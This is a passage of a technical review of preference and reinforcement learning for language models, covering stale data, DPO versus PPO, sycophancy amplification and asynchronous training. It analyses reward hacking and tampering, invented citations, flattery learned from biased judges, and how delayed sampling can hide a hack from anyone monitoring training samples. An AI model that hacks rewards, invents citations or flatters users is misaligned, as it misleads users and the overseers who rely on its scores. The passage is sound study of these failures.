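Copying an expected answer is reward hacking, and rewriting the test is both reward hacking and reward tampering. Neither shows that the model wireheads in the narrow sense. Turner's essay proposes a stricter standard: a reward optimizer would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A model in Countdown-Code never faces that choice, because a correct solution and a hack both pass the test. A model that prefers the hack may have learned only that it is the easier way to pass.

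The spread to HumanEval looks more like evidence of a general aim than a single habit would, and Khalifa and colleagues interpret it as a disposition to exploit imperfect measures. But a model that tries to pass the visible tests by any means would behave the same way, even if it did not aim for the reward its trainer computes afterwards. Its written reasoning might not distinguish these aims either, since "to get the reward" can be shorthand for doing well. A more direct experiment would let the trained model choose between solving a problem for no score and getting a score for a problem it leaves unsolved.

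## Preference training on fresh or old responses

The models in Countdown-Code exploited a flaw that was in the test from the start. A reward model can become less reliable during training without changing, because the policy starts writing responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train chatbots on human preferences, has two stages. People first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model $r$ to their choices. Most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a judge prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of winning. In the second stage, the policy learns to maximize

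$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy, usually the model as it was before this training. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's responses. It measures how far the policy has moved, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

Data can go stale at both stages. An earlier policy may have written the responses that people compared, and it may also have written the ones the policy now trains on. Common methods combine the two differently:

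| Method | Comparisons behind the scores | Responses the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | fixed | fixed |
| PPO with one reward model | fixed | fresh |
| Iterative DPO with one reward model | fixed | fresh each round |
| Iterated RLHF | new each round | fresh |

PPO with a single reward model is usually called on-policy. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) also classes it as offline reinforcement learning, because the reward model scoring its fresh responses was trained on old data.

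### How a rare error spreads

Suppose 1% of the reference policy's responses support a claim with an invented citation. If developers collect 1,000 pairs of responses, about 20 ($1-0.99^2\approx 2\%$) contain such a response. Judges who look up the citation prefer the other answer 80% of the time, so an invented citation should lower a response's reward by about 1.4 points. But the reward model scores these responses 1 point higher than the other answer, because invented citations look like real ones, which judges like. This mistake adds about 0.61 to the reward model's training loss on each affected pair, but only 0.012 to its average loss over all pairs, so training does little to remove it.

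The policy that maximizes the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With $\beta=0.2$, a lead of one point multiplies the odds of an invented citation by $e^5\approx 148$, which takes them from 1 in 99 to about 3 to 2. The new policy invents a citation 60% of the time. Training it only on its own latest responses doesn't prevent this, because the error is in the scores.

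If the developers collect 1,000 pairs from the new policy, about 840 contain at least one response with an invented citation. In 480 of those, only one response has an invented citation, and the other response wins about 384 times. The same mistake would now add 0.29 to the reward model's average loss, so retraining corrects it. With the right reward, invented citations fall to about one response in 100,000.

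New comparisons correct the reward model's error only if the judges check the citations. If the judges don't look them up and prefer responses with citations 73% of the time, the comparisons reinforce the error and the policy keeps inventing citations.

### Refreshing the reward model

Overoptimization occurs when a policy's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. To measure overoptimization, researchers need to know the true quality, so they usually use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and train a smaller reward model on its labels.

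*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used this set-up to test four rounds of new comparisons. Each round collected response pairs from the latest policy for 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models 70 or 160 million, and the gold model 7 billion.

After one round, policies more than about 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) from the reference had overoptimized so badly that their gold scores were negative. For comparison, the shift from 1% to 60% invented citations is about 2 nats. When the policy restarted from the original model in each round, gold scores stayed positive in later rounds even at these distances. The gap between the two reward models narrowed, but most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization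 remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from every round gave the highest gold scores, better than using only the latest batch. Part of this advantage comes from having up to four times as much data, but a mixed sample the same size as the latest batch still did slightly better than that batch. Old comparisons still contain information about responses the policy has stopped producing but might return to.

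The starting policy for each round also mattered. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice. Runs that continued from the previous round's policy, using a mixed sample of comparisons, overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model may not fix a policy that has lost most of its variety, because it can only score the responses the policy still produces.

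The gold model defines quality in these experiments, so its judgments are correct by definition. The experiments show how well new comparisons correct a reward model's errors when the judges are right.

### What DPO leaves undetermined

DPO avoids a separate reward model by solving the formula for the best policy for its reward, which gives $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. In a comparison of two responses to one prompt, the $Z$ term cancels. Substituting this reward into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

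$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The loss depends only on the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and the dataset compares only the first two. A policy with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% has the same loss as one with 8%, 1% and 91%, because both make the first response eight times as likely as the second. The second policy nearly always gives the third response, which nobody has judged. If the second policy trained on its own samples, the third response would appear immediately. A judge could then score it, and the policy would incur a KL penalty of about 3.3 nats, compared with 0.4 for the first policy.

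*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme version in which the reference policy never produces the third response, yet a policy that minimizes the DPO loss produces it 90% of the time. Real language models share parameters between responses, so training on two of them also affects the third, which can help or harm. In the paper's small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, one response was missing from the data, and DPO raised its probability from 11% to 23%.

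Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyse the problem in terms of coverage, which measures how well the data represents the responses a policy might give. Global coverage requires a constant $C$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

for every policy $\pi$, prompt and response. In the three-response example $C$ is 50, because a policy could always give the response that the reference gives 2% of the time. For a language model it is astronomically large. Local coverage requires the bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage to guarantee the best policy, while local coverage is enough for RLHF with fresh samples. RLHF can measure its KL divergence on its own responses and so stay within the region the data covers. A policy trained with DPO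 can end up infinitely far from the reference by the same measure.

This suggests that fresh responses could help even if nobody judges them. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, a method that learns preferences from a fixed dataset and uses fresh, unlabelled responses only to compute the KL penalty. On a summarization task, HyPO's summaries won more comparisons than DPO's, and its model stayed closer to the reference model.

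Fresh data may not fix every weakness of the DPO loss. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, under mild assumptions, that if DPO or a similar method improves a model on prompts it handles badly, it must make the model worse on prompts it already handles ideally. Moving the policy away from the reference can almost always lower the loss further, even where the reference is already right. Online DPO uses the same loss, so sampling new responses would probably not remove this effect.

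### The 2024 experiments

DPO's popularity led several groups to ask in 2024 whether training needed fresh responses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran the most tightly controlled comparison, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained all policies with the same loss, IPO, which is related to DPO, and varied the source of the responses. The offline policies learned directly from a fixed set of comparisons, while the online policies learned from their own responses, judged by a preference model trained on the same comparisons. The online policies therefore had no extra information about what the gold judge preferred.

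On all four tasks, the online policies reached higher peak performance than the offline ones and generally did better at the same KL divergence. Both eventually overoptimized. The preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data, which is the same staleness as in the citation example.

Tang and colleagues then saved every pair that online training had produced, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Although the responses and labels were the same, the result was hardly better than ordinary offline training on three of the four tasks. Shuffling the pairs only lightly did no harm. Data coverage therefore can't be the whole explanation, and it seems to matter that a policy sees each pair around the time it would write such responses itself. In another test, they built a dataset from the responses of the finished online policies,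 which won most of their comparisons. Offline training on this dataset barely improved on the starting model, whereas training on responses close to the starting policy's own did help.

Tajwar and colleagues separately varied three things: whether a method sampled fresh responses, how often it reused them, and whether it actively lowered the probability of bad responses, as DPO and PPO do but plain imitation doesn't. Fresh sampling helped most when the best responses were unlikely under the reference policy. If the reference policy already gave good responses often, imitating the preferred ones could be enough. Lowering the probability of bad responses also helped, and its benefit added to that of fresh sampling.

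Xu and colleagues found that DPO did poorly on hard programming problems even when it trained on fresh responses. On the CodeContests benchmark, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 15.2% of problems after supervised fine-tuning. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2% and DPO on fixed pairs to zero. The tests used to grade the programs were almost perfectly accurate, so a stale reward model can't explain the difference. PPO and iterative DPO differ in both their loss and how often they sample, and this experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

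Some of the benefit that earlier comparisons credited to fresh responses may have come from the separate preference model that labels the pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) reports controlled experiments in which this model was a key reason for iterative DPO's advantage. Zhang therefore trains a preference model on the fixed data, then trains the policy to match its estimated probabilities, without sampling new responses. Tang and colleagues had also found that a separate preference model judged pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size, but in their experiments better judgement didn't go with better responses.

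### Old pairs first, fresh pairs later

Fresh responses are of limited use if the model writes no good ones. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO for two rounds. Each round used either a fixed public dataset or the model's own responses, and the same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate, as a percentage, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

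| Training pairs | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Dataset | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Dataset, then dataset | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Dataset, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then dataset | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Every time, Llama-3, which Meta had already trained on preferences, gained more from its own responses, while Phi-2 gained more from the dataset. Zephyr did best with the dataset first and its own responses second. Sun and colleagues propose that a model in an early stage of training needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers, and in a later stage needs good examples close to what it can already do. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B behaved like models in the early stage.

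To separate the effect of response quality from that of which model wrote the responses, they also trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than those in the dataset but less varied. In the first round, Llama-3's responses added 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own and far less than the dataset's 12.7. After a first round on the dataset, Llama-3's responses added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more of the dataset and 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses. Much of the benefit in the second round therefore came from better responses, though Zephyr's own still helped most.

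Sun and colleagues suggest switching from the dataset's responses to the model's own once the judge prefers the model's in more than half of comparisons. Before training, Llama-3 won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. The test was wrong once in these runs, when Zephyr won 58% after a round of training on its own responses but still gained more from the dataset. Training on the dataset first and then on the model's own responses isn't safe for every method. With another loss, SLiC-HF, Llama-3's score fell from 28.9% to 12.7% when it was trained in that order.

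These results fit Tajwar and colleagues' finding that fresh sampling helps most when good responses are unlikely, provided they are not practically absent. Zhao and colleagues note that outside data can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce.

### Greedy collection in theory

With fresh sampling, a policy might keep collecting comparisons on the responses it already favours and miss better ones. Designers can add a bonus for responses whose reward is uncertain. A greedy method works without this bonus: it fits the reward model to the comparisons so far, finds the best policy for that reward and KL penalty, and uses this policy to sample the next pairs. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that the greedy method's regret, meaning its total loss compared with the ideal policy, grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

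The KL penalty helps explain why such a simple method can work. If rewards are bounded, the policy formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a limited factor, so the policy can still sample any response the reference could produce.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain how online DPO can outperform offline DPO. If the first batch of comparisons is large enough, the next policy is closer to the ideal policy and its responses cover the ideal policy's responses better. This makes the next batch more informative, so the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, online DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, while any method limited to pairs from the starting policy needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case.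 Ignoring constants, for $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is $4.6\,C$ comparisons against $10{,}000\,C$.

The coverage constant $C$ appears in both formulas and can grow exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the ideal one. If a model almost never writes a good response, even the first useful batch may be too large to collect. Kim and colleagues also design a mixed sampling scheme that avoids this dependence on $C$ by choosing part of the data in advance, and they prove that two rounds are enough.

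The advantage of fresh data also depends on what the learner has to get right. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, considers only whether the learned reward ranks the best response first. By this standard, the total regret of greedy online training stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. Offline learning from the reference policy's responses is also fast, with an error that falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate. The result requires a clear gap between the best response and all others. Kim and colleagues found a much larger difference between online and offline learning, but for the harder task of recovering the right probability for every response.

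Both analyses assume that judges' choices follow the true reward, apart from the random variation in the Bradley–Terry model, but human judges also make systematic errors.

### Errors the judges share

Flattery is the best-studied example. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people comparing responses are more likely to prefer a response that matches the user's views. A reward model trained on such comparisons learns to reward agreement, and a policy trained on fresh responses has more opportunities to find agreeable phrasing that scores well.

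Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that, to a first approximation, training increases agreement with a user's stated belief if the starting policy's agreeing responses have a higher average reward than its other responses. Suppose the starting policy agrees with a user's mistaken belief 30% of the time, and judges prefer the agreeing response in 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.2. With $\beta=0.2$, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 2.7, so a small bias in the judges raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 54%.

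New comparisons from the same judges would give the same 55%, so they don't correct the bias. Whether they make it worse depends on the reference policy. In the greedy training that Kang analyses, the KL penalty is always measured against the original model, so agreement stays at 54% however many rounds follow. Xu and colleagues' iterative DPO instead uses the latest model as the reference in each round, so the odds of agreement rise by the same factor each time, and agreement goes from 54% to 76% to 90%. Repeated training on the old pairs with a moving reference would have the same effect if the learned reward were the same, so the increase doesn't come from the fresh responses.

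Fresh responses add a danger when a rare kind of flattery works especially well. As with reward hacks, a long training run is likely to sample a phrase too rare to appear in a fixed dataset of comparisons. If the reward model scores the phrase highly, the policy will use it more often, and the next round of comparisons will include it hundreds of times. The judges can then stop it if they recognize it as flattery, but if they like it, their choices will train the reward model to give it high scores more reliably.

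Better handling of noisy labels solves only part of this problem. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds an estimated error term for each comparison, with a penalty that keeps most of these terms at zero. This suits a dataset with some careless or malicious labels. But if most judges slightly prefer flattery, few individual labels look wrong, so the method is unlikely to treat them as errors.

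Shapira and colleagues correct the reward directly by subtracting a penalty for agreement, just large enough to keep training from increasing flattery. Of the policies that meet this condition, their solution is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy. The method requires developers to know about the bias and be able to recognize agreement, which is easier for a stated belief than for an invented citation.

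### Preference scores and safety

Most of the experiments that favour fresh responses measure how often one model's answers beat another's, as judged by a third model. All of Sun and colleagues' results are of this kind. A higher win rate can come from clearer writing or more detail, and it doesn't show that a model is less likely to deceive its users or help with a crime. When Tang and colleagues tested harmlessness, the online policies at their peak led by less than they did on summarization or helpfulness.

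Xu and colleagues provide more direct evidence from SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for helpfulness and safety. Before preference training, a 7-billion-parameter model gave safe responses 41.6% of the time, according to a classifier not used in the training. DPO on the fixed pairs raised this only to 55.4%. Iterative DPO reached 99.9% and PPO 99.5%.

However, much of the gap closed without fresh responses. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the dataset before running DPO raised the rate to 71.8%, and removing pairs whose two responses were both safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Training on fresh responses also did not always make the model more helpful. After four rounds, iterative DPO scored −2.96 on helpfulness, lower than the model before preference training (−2.62), while PPO scored 1.69.

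The classifier checked single responses for harmful content, so a model could pass and still flatter its users. Telling someone their flawed business plan is excellent would probably count as safe.

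## Stale samples inside a reinforcement learning run

Experiments on preference training usually treat PPO's responses as fresh. In large training runs, though, a response is often several updates old by the time the model learns from it, and even a new one can come from a policy slightly different from the one being trained.

A reinforcement learning run on a language model repeats three stages, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) calls generation, assessment and training. If every update waits for the slowest response, much of the hardware sits idle. On some coding tasks, a single attempt can take more than 100 minutes (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026, *Prosperity Before Collapse*). In asynchronous training, some machines keep writing responses while others update the model. This cut the average time per training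 step from 97 seconds to 26 in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026).

### From sampling to update

Suppose a machine starts writing a long proof when the trainer has made 100 updates. Halfway through, it receives the weights from update 102 and writes the rest with those. The trainer reaches update 103 as the proof ends, and the proof then waits in a pool until update 107. By then, half of its tokens are 7 updates old and half are 5, so its average staleness is 6. Li and colleagues split this average into the lag from writing, which is 2 here, and the lag from waiting in the pool, which is 4.

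Large batches add further delay. A system may collect enough responses for 128 updates and then work through them in order, so the samples go from fresh at the first update to 127 updates old at the last.

Even without any delay, the run would not be exactly on-policy, because most systems use one program to write responses quickly and another to compute updates. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers and order additions differently, so they give the same token different probabilities, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences of up to 1.0 for a few tokens, meaning one program gives the token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0.

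*FP8-RL* (2026) lists several ways to reduce this mismatch at its source, such as making the two programs' calculations agree bit for bit or using a number format with finer rounding in both. In models that send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, the trainer can record which ones the sampling program chose and use the same ones in the update.

A single token can therefore have three relevant probabilities: one from the sampling program ($\mu$), one from the training program with the same weights ($\pi_{\text{old}}$), and one from the current model ($\pi_\theta$). The full importance ratio is the product of two factors:

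$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu}=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}$$

The first factor measures how far the updates have moved the model since sampling, and the second measures the mismatch between the programs.

### Why long responses are hard to correct

A response's ratio is the product of its token ratios, so small differences compound. If the ratio is 1.02 on each of 500 tokens, the ratio for the whole response is about 20,000.

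The problem remains even if the differences go in both directions. Suppose each token's log-ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 500 tokens, the variances add up to $500\times 0.1^2=5$. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative as the weighted ones. If the log-ratios are normally distributed, it is a fraction $e^{-5}$ of the actual number of samples, so 1,000 responses are about as informative as seven equally weighted ones. *Stable Asynchrony* found that a collapse in the effective sample size reliably predicts when the updates become noisy. It proposes lowering the learning rate whenever the effective sample size falls, which kept training stable with samples 128 steps old.

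Under the same assumptions, weighting each token separately keeps 99% of the effective sample size, but it introduces bias. A token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token given the text before it, but not for how often the current model would have written that text. If the old model began half its proofs with an approach that the current model has abandoned, training with token weights still treats the later steps of those proofs as though the approach were common.

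### Clipping, discarding and moving the anchor

Truncated importance sampling caps each token's weight, often at 2. PPO's clip instead stops a token from contributing once its ratio has moved too far in the direction of the update. Stale samples start further from the current model, so the clip removes more of their tokens. Zheng and colleagues examined 90 million tokens from a run on samples at least 256 updates old. The tokens with the most extreme ratios tended to be those where the model spread its probability over several continuations, and these are often the most useful for learning. Without the clip, accuracy was much higher at first, sometimes as high as with fresh samples, but training eventually collapsed.

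M2PO averages the squared log-ratio over a batch and removes the most extreme tokens until the average falls to 0.04. Squaring keeps large positive and negative values from cancelling out. M2PO removed 0.06% of tokens, compared with 1.22% for the ordinary clip.

Other methods evaluate the response as a whole. *P1-VL* (2026) discards a response if the geometric mean of its token ratios exceeds a threshold. For the response with a ratio of 20,000, this mean is only 1.02, so length alone no longer produces an extreme value. But an isolated error can have little effect on the mean. If one token has a ratio of 100 and the other 499 have a ratio of 1, the mean is only 1.009. GSPO, another common method, clips a similar length-adjusted ratio.

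A system can also discard responses because they are old. Dropping the oldest first tends to remove long responses, which often come from harder problems. Li and colleagues therefore count all the time a response spends waiting, but discount the time spent writing it if newer weights still give the text similar probabilities. Qwen3-8B trained with this rule averaged 41.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 39.2% when discarding by age alone and 36.3% when keeping everything. Strict age limits aren't always worthwhile. *RLAX* (2025) describes a large run in which a looser limit gave similar gains in reward per step and cut the time per step from 75 seconds to 45.

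PPO's old policy both produces the data and serves as the anchor from which the clip measures how far the model has moved. These roles conflict when samples are stale. Suppose the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 0.2, a more recent version gave it 0.3, and the current model gives it 0.33. Measured from the sampling policy, the ratio is $0.33/0.2=1.65$, so a clip at 1.2 stops the model from learning from this token if its advantage is positive. Decoupled PPO, which *QaRL* (2026) traces to Hilton and colleagues, uses the recent version as the anchor. The ratio is then $0.33/0.3=1.1$, which is below the clip, so the model can learn from the token. A separate weight of $0.3/0.2=1.5$ corrects for the difference between the sampling policy and the anchor.

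A different approach avoids the ratio to the sampling policy altogether. Like DPO, it starts from the best policy for a given reward and KL penalty. For that policy, the adjusted reward

$$R=r-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

is the same for every response to a prompt. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a loss for a group of $m$ responses:

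$$\beta\log\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{R_i/\beta}\right)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m R_i$$

GGPO's loss is zero exactly when all the adjusted rewards are equal, whichever policy generated the responses. The method still depends on the old policy to supply useful responses, since it can't compare responses that policy never generated.

### Experiments on asynchronous training

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) began this line of work for language models in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained small Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts and varied the number of updates per round of sampling from 1 to 64. PPO's win rate, judged by a larger "gold" reward model, hardly changed between one update and two but was much lower at 64. Online DPO was the most robust method and the only one that still learned reasonably well at 64 updates. Larger policies were also less affected by older samples, but larger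 reward models didn't help.

Online DPO matched synchronous training when its samples were only one update old. Training an 8-billion-parameter chatbot this way was about 40% faster, with no loss of quality as judged by GPT-4.

Later experiments on mathematics used much longer delays. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and no further correction. Training was stable with fresh samples. It collapsed around step 220 when the samples were 8 updates old, around step 150 at 16 updates, and around step 130 at 32, and it never recovered.

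One paper found that successive gradients are nearly perpendicular when training on fresh samples but point in similar directions before a collapse. Repeated updates in one direction add up, so the model overshoots. The paper's correction shrinks the part of each gradient that lies along the previous one, and skips the update if the two are too closely aligned. On Qwen3-8B with samples 16 updates old, the corrected run averaged 53.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 53.8% for fresh samples, 49.8% for M2PO and 48.0% for plain GRPO.

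*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of updates between refreshes of the sampler, $S$, and the learning rate, $\eta$. Two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, stayed stable whenever $S\eta$ was at most $1.6\times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed whenever it was $3.2\times 10^{-6}$ or more. Doubling $S$ therefore roughly halves the highest stable learning rate.

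Among the runs that collapsed, the delay did not affect when they collapsed. They collapsed after about $3.2\times 10^{-5}/\eta$ updates, which is 32 updates at the highest learning rate among these runs and 320 at the lowest. A lower rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it. With $S=32$, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, but had not collapsed after about 1,400 updates at $8\times 10^{-8}$. Most settings had only one run, though three runs of this model at $S=32$ gave the same collapse times.

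These experiments also show that the gradient test can give little warning near the boundary, where the gradients of an unstable run looked like those of a stable one until shortly before the collapse.

Zhang and Zhang tested delays from 8 to 128 on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with 8,000 updates per run. GGPO's average over five benchmarks stayed between 46.3% and 46.6%. GRPO's stayed at about 43% up to a delay of 64, then fell to 39.0% at 128. Truncated importance weights raised the 39.0% to 40.7%.

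### What the disagreement turns on

GRPO fails with samples 8 updates old in some of these results, but works almost normally with samples 64 updates old in others. M2PO matches fresh training with samples at least 256 updates old in its developers' tests, but falls four points short of fresh training with samples 16 updates old in the *GAC* comparison.

Part of the conflict comes from researchers measuring the age of samples differently. In the GGPO experiments, a delay of 128 means samples are between 0 and 127 updates old, with an average age of about 64. In the M2PO experiments, "256" is a minimum age. *GAC* counts how many updates the sampling policy lags behind.

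The number of updates is also a poor measure of how far the policy has moved, because that depends on the learning rate too. Even the product $S\eta$ isn't comparable between set-ups. Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, ran GRPO on a different model with a product 40 times as high as one that made the Llama models collapse, and training was still working after 100 updates.

Pan also shows how a small implementation choice can reverse a comparison. When the sampler received new weights only every 96 updates, clipped GRPO's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from over 70% to 10–28%. The logs showed that the clip had not affected any tokens. The software computed $\pi_{\text{old}}$ from the learner's current weights instead of using the probabilities recorded at sampling, so with one update per batch, the clipped ratio was always exactly 1, however old the samples were. Truncated importance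 weights based on the recorded probabilities brought final accuracy to 76–79%.

In Pan's second training program, a faulty queue fed the same 48 responses to the first 33 updates. Truncated importance sampling then collapsed to a reward of zero in all four runs. It learned steadily when each update received new responses and the schedule of sample ages stayed the same. Both faults had made the method under test, which doesn't use the sampler's probabilities, look better than its rivals.

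Pan's findings may explain some of the conflicting results on GRPO. Zhang and Zhang's version computed its ratio from the recorded probabilities, so clipping could take effect, and it lost accuracy gradually. A run where clipping has no effect should behave more like Zheng and colleagues' unclipped run, which did well and then collapsed. It isn't clear that this explains the early collapses in *GAC*, which also defines its ratio relative to the sampling policy. A difference in learning rate could also cause them.

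The table compares ordinary and corrected training within each study. The benchmarks differ, so only the numbers in a row are comparable.

| Study and model | Age of samples, in updates | Ordinary stale training | Corrected | Fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 16 | 48.0% | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | varies | 36.3% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Zhang and Zhang, Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0 to 127 | 39.0% | 46.4% | not tested |
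| Pan, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 to 95 | 10–28% | 76–79% | not tested |

Old samples evidently contain enough information for a model to improve at maths, and much of the damage comes from how the update uses them. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with an off-policy method that equalled or beat GRPO on competition maths and coding. These results don't establish a safe delay for a new model. In most of the comparisons, the researchers had designed the winning method themselves, and Pan's runs lasted only 100 updates, which may be too few to reveal a delayed collapse.

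### Consequences for alignment

We found no study that measures reward hacking as staleness varies, and none of the experiments above measures refusals or honesty. Nearly all of them use a program to check answers to maths problems, which leaves a model little to exploit.

The closest evidence comes from Noukhovitch and colleagues, who compared PPO's gold win rate with its distance from the starting model. Every delay produced the same curve, and older samples only slowed the model's progress along it. If stale samples encouraged overoptimization, the win rate should have been lower at the same distance. This is mildly reassuring, but the experiment used a 410-million-parameter model writing summaries, and the gold model's win rate doesn't measure whether people would have found the summaries honest.

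The usual definition of stability can also miss alignment failures. Song and colleagues call a run collapsed when its training reward drops sharply. A model that learned to fool its checker would get more reward, so its run would count as stable. Correcting for the sampling policy also doesn't fix a wrong score, whether the score comes from a flawed test or an outdated reward model.

GGPO's robustness depends on moving the KL anchor to the current model every 160 updates. With the original model as a fixed anchor, its score at a delay of 8 was 33.0% instead of 46.6%. If each 160-update round reached its optimum, 50 rounds would weaken the KL penalty fiftyfold. This is harmless if the reward is exactly right, but if judges slightly favour flattery, moving the anchor removes the limit on how far training can amplify their bias, as a moving reference does in preference training.

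A delay in sending new weights to the sampler may slow the spread of a hack while making the hack harder to notice. Suppose hacks score 1, everything else scores 0, and the model hacks 1% of the time at first. Suppose also that each update raises the log-odds of hacking by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of hacks in the samples. With fresh samples, the hacking rate passes 50% after about 110 updates. If the sampler receives new weights only every 32 updates and nothing corrects for the delay, it takes 147 updates.

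During updates 129 to 160, all the samples come from a model that hacks 12% of the time, while the hacking rate of the model being trained rises from 12% to 81%. Anyone monitoring the run through its training samples would miss most of that change until the next refresh. Pan's runs avoided this issue for accuracy by testing the current weights on separate problems every ten updates. Developers could check for hacking in the same way.

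## Side effects of training on a model's own or another's outputs

Training an aligned model to solve maths problems can also change how it answers medical questions or whether it refuses to help with a crime. Several experiments suggest that a model keeps more of its earlier behaviour when it learns from its own fresh responses, though the same kind of training can pass on another model's misalignment.

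### Why fresh samples keep a model near its starting point

Many tasks have more than one perfect solution. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find the solutions closest in KL divergence to the starting model. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever answers the dataset contains, however far away they are.

Suppose we ask a model to name an even digit. At first it answers 2 with probability 40%, 4 with 8%, 8 with 2%, and 7, which is wrong, with 50%. If we sample its answers and keep only the correct ones, the proportions become 80%, 16% and 4%. For any policy $q$ that is always correct,

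$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}\left(q\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\right)+\log\frac{1}{\pi_0(\text{correct})}$$

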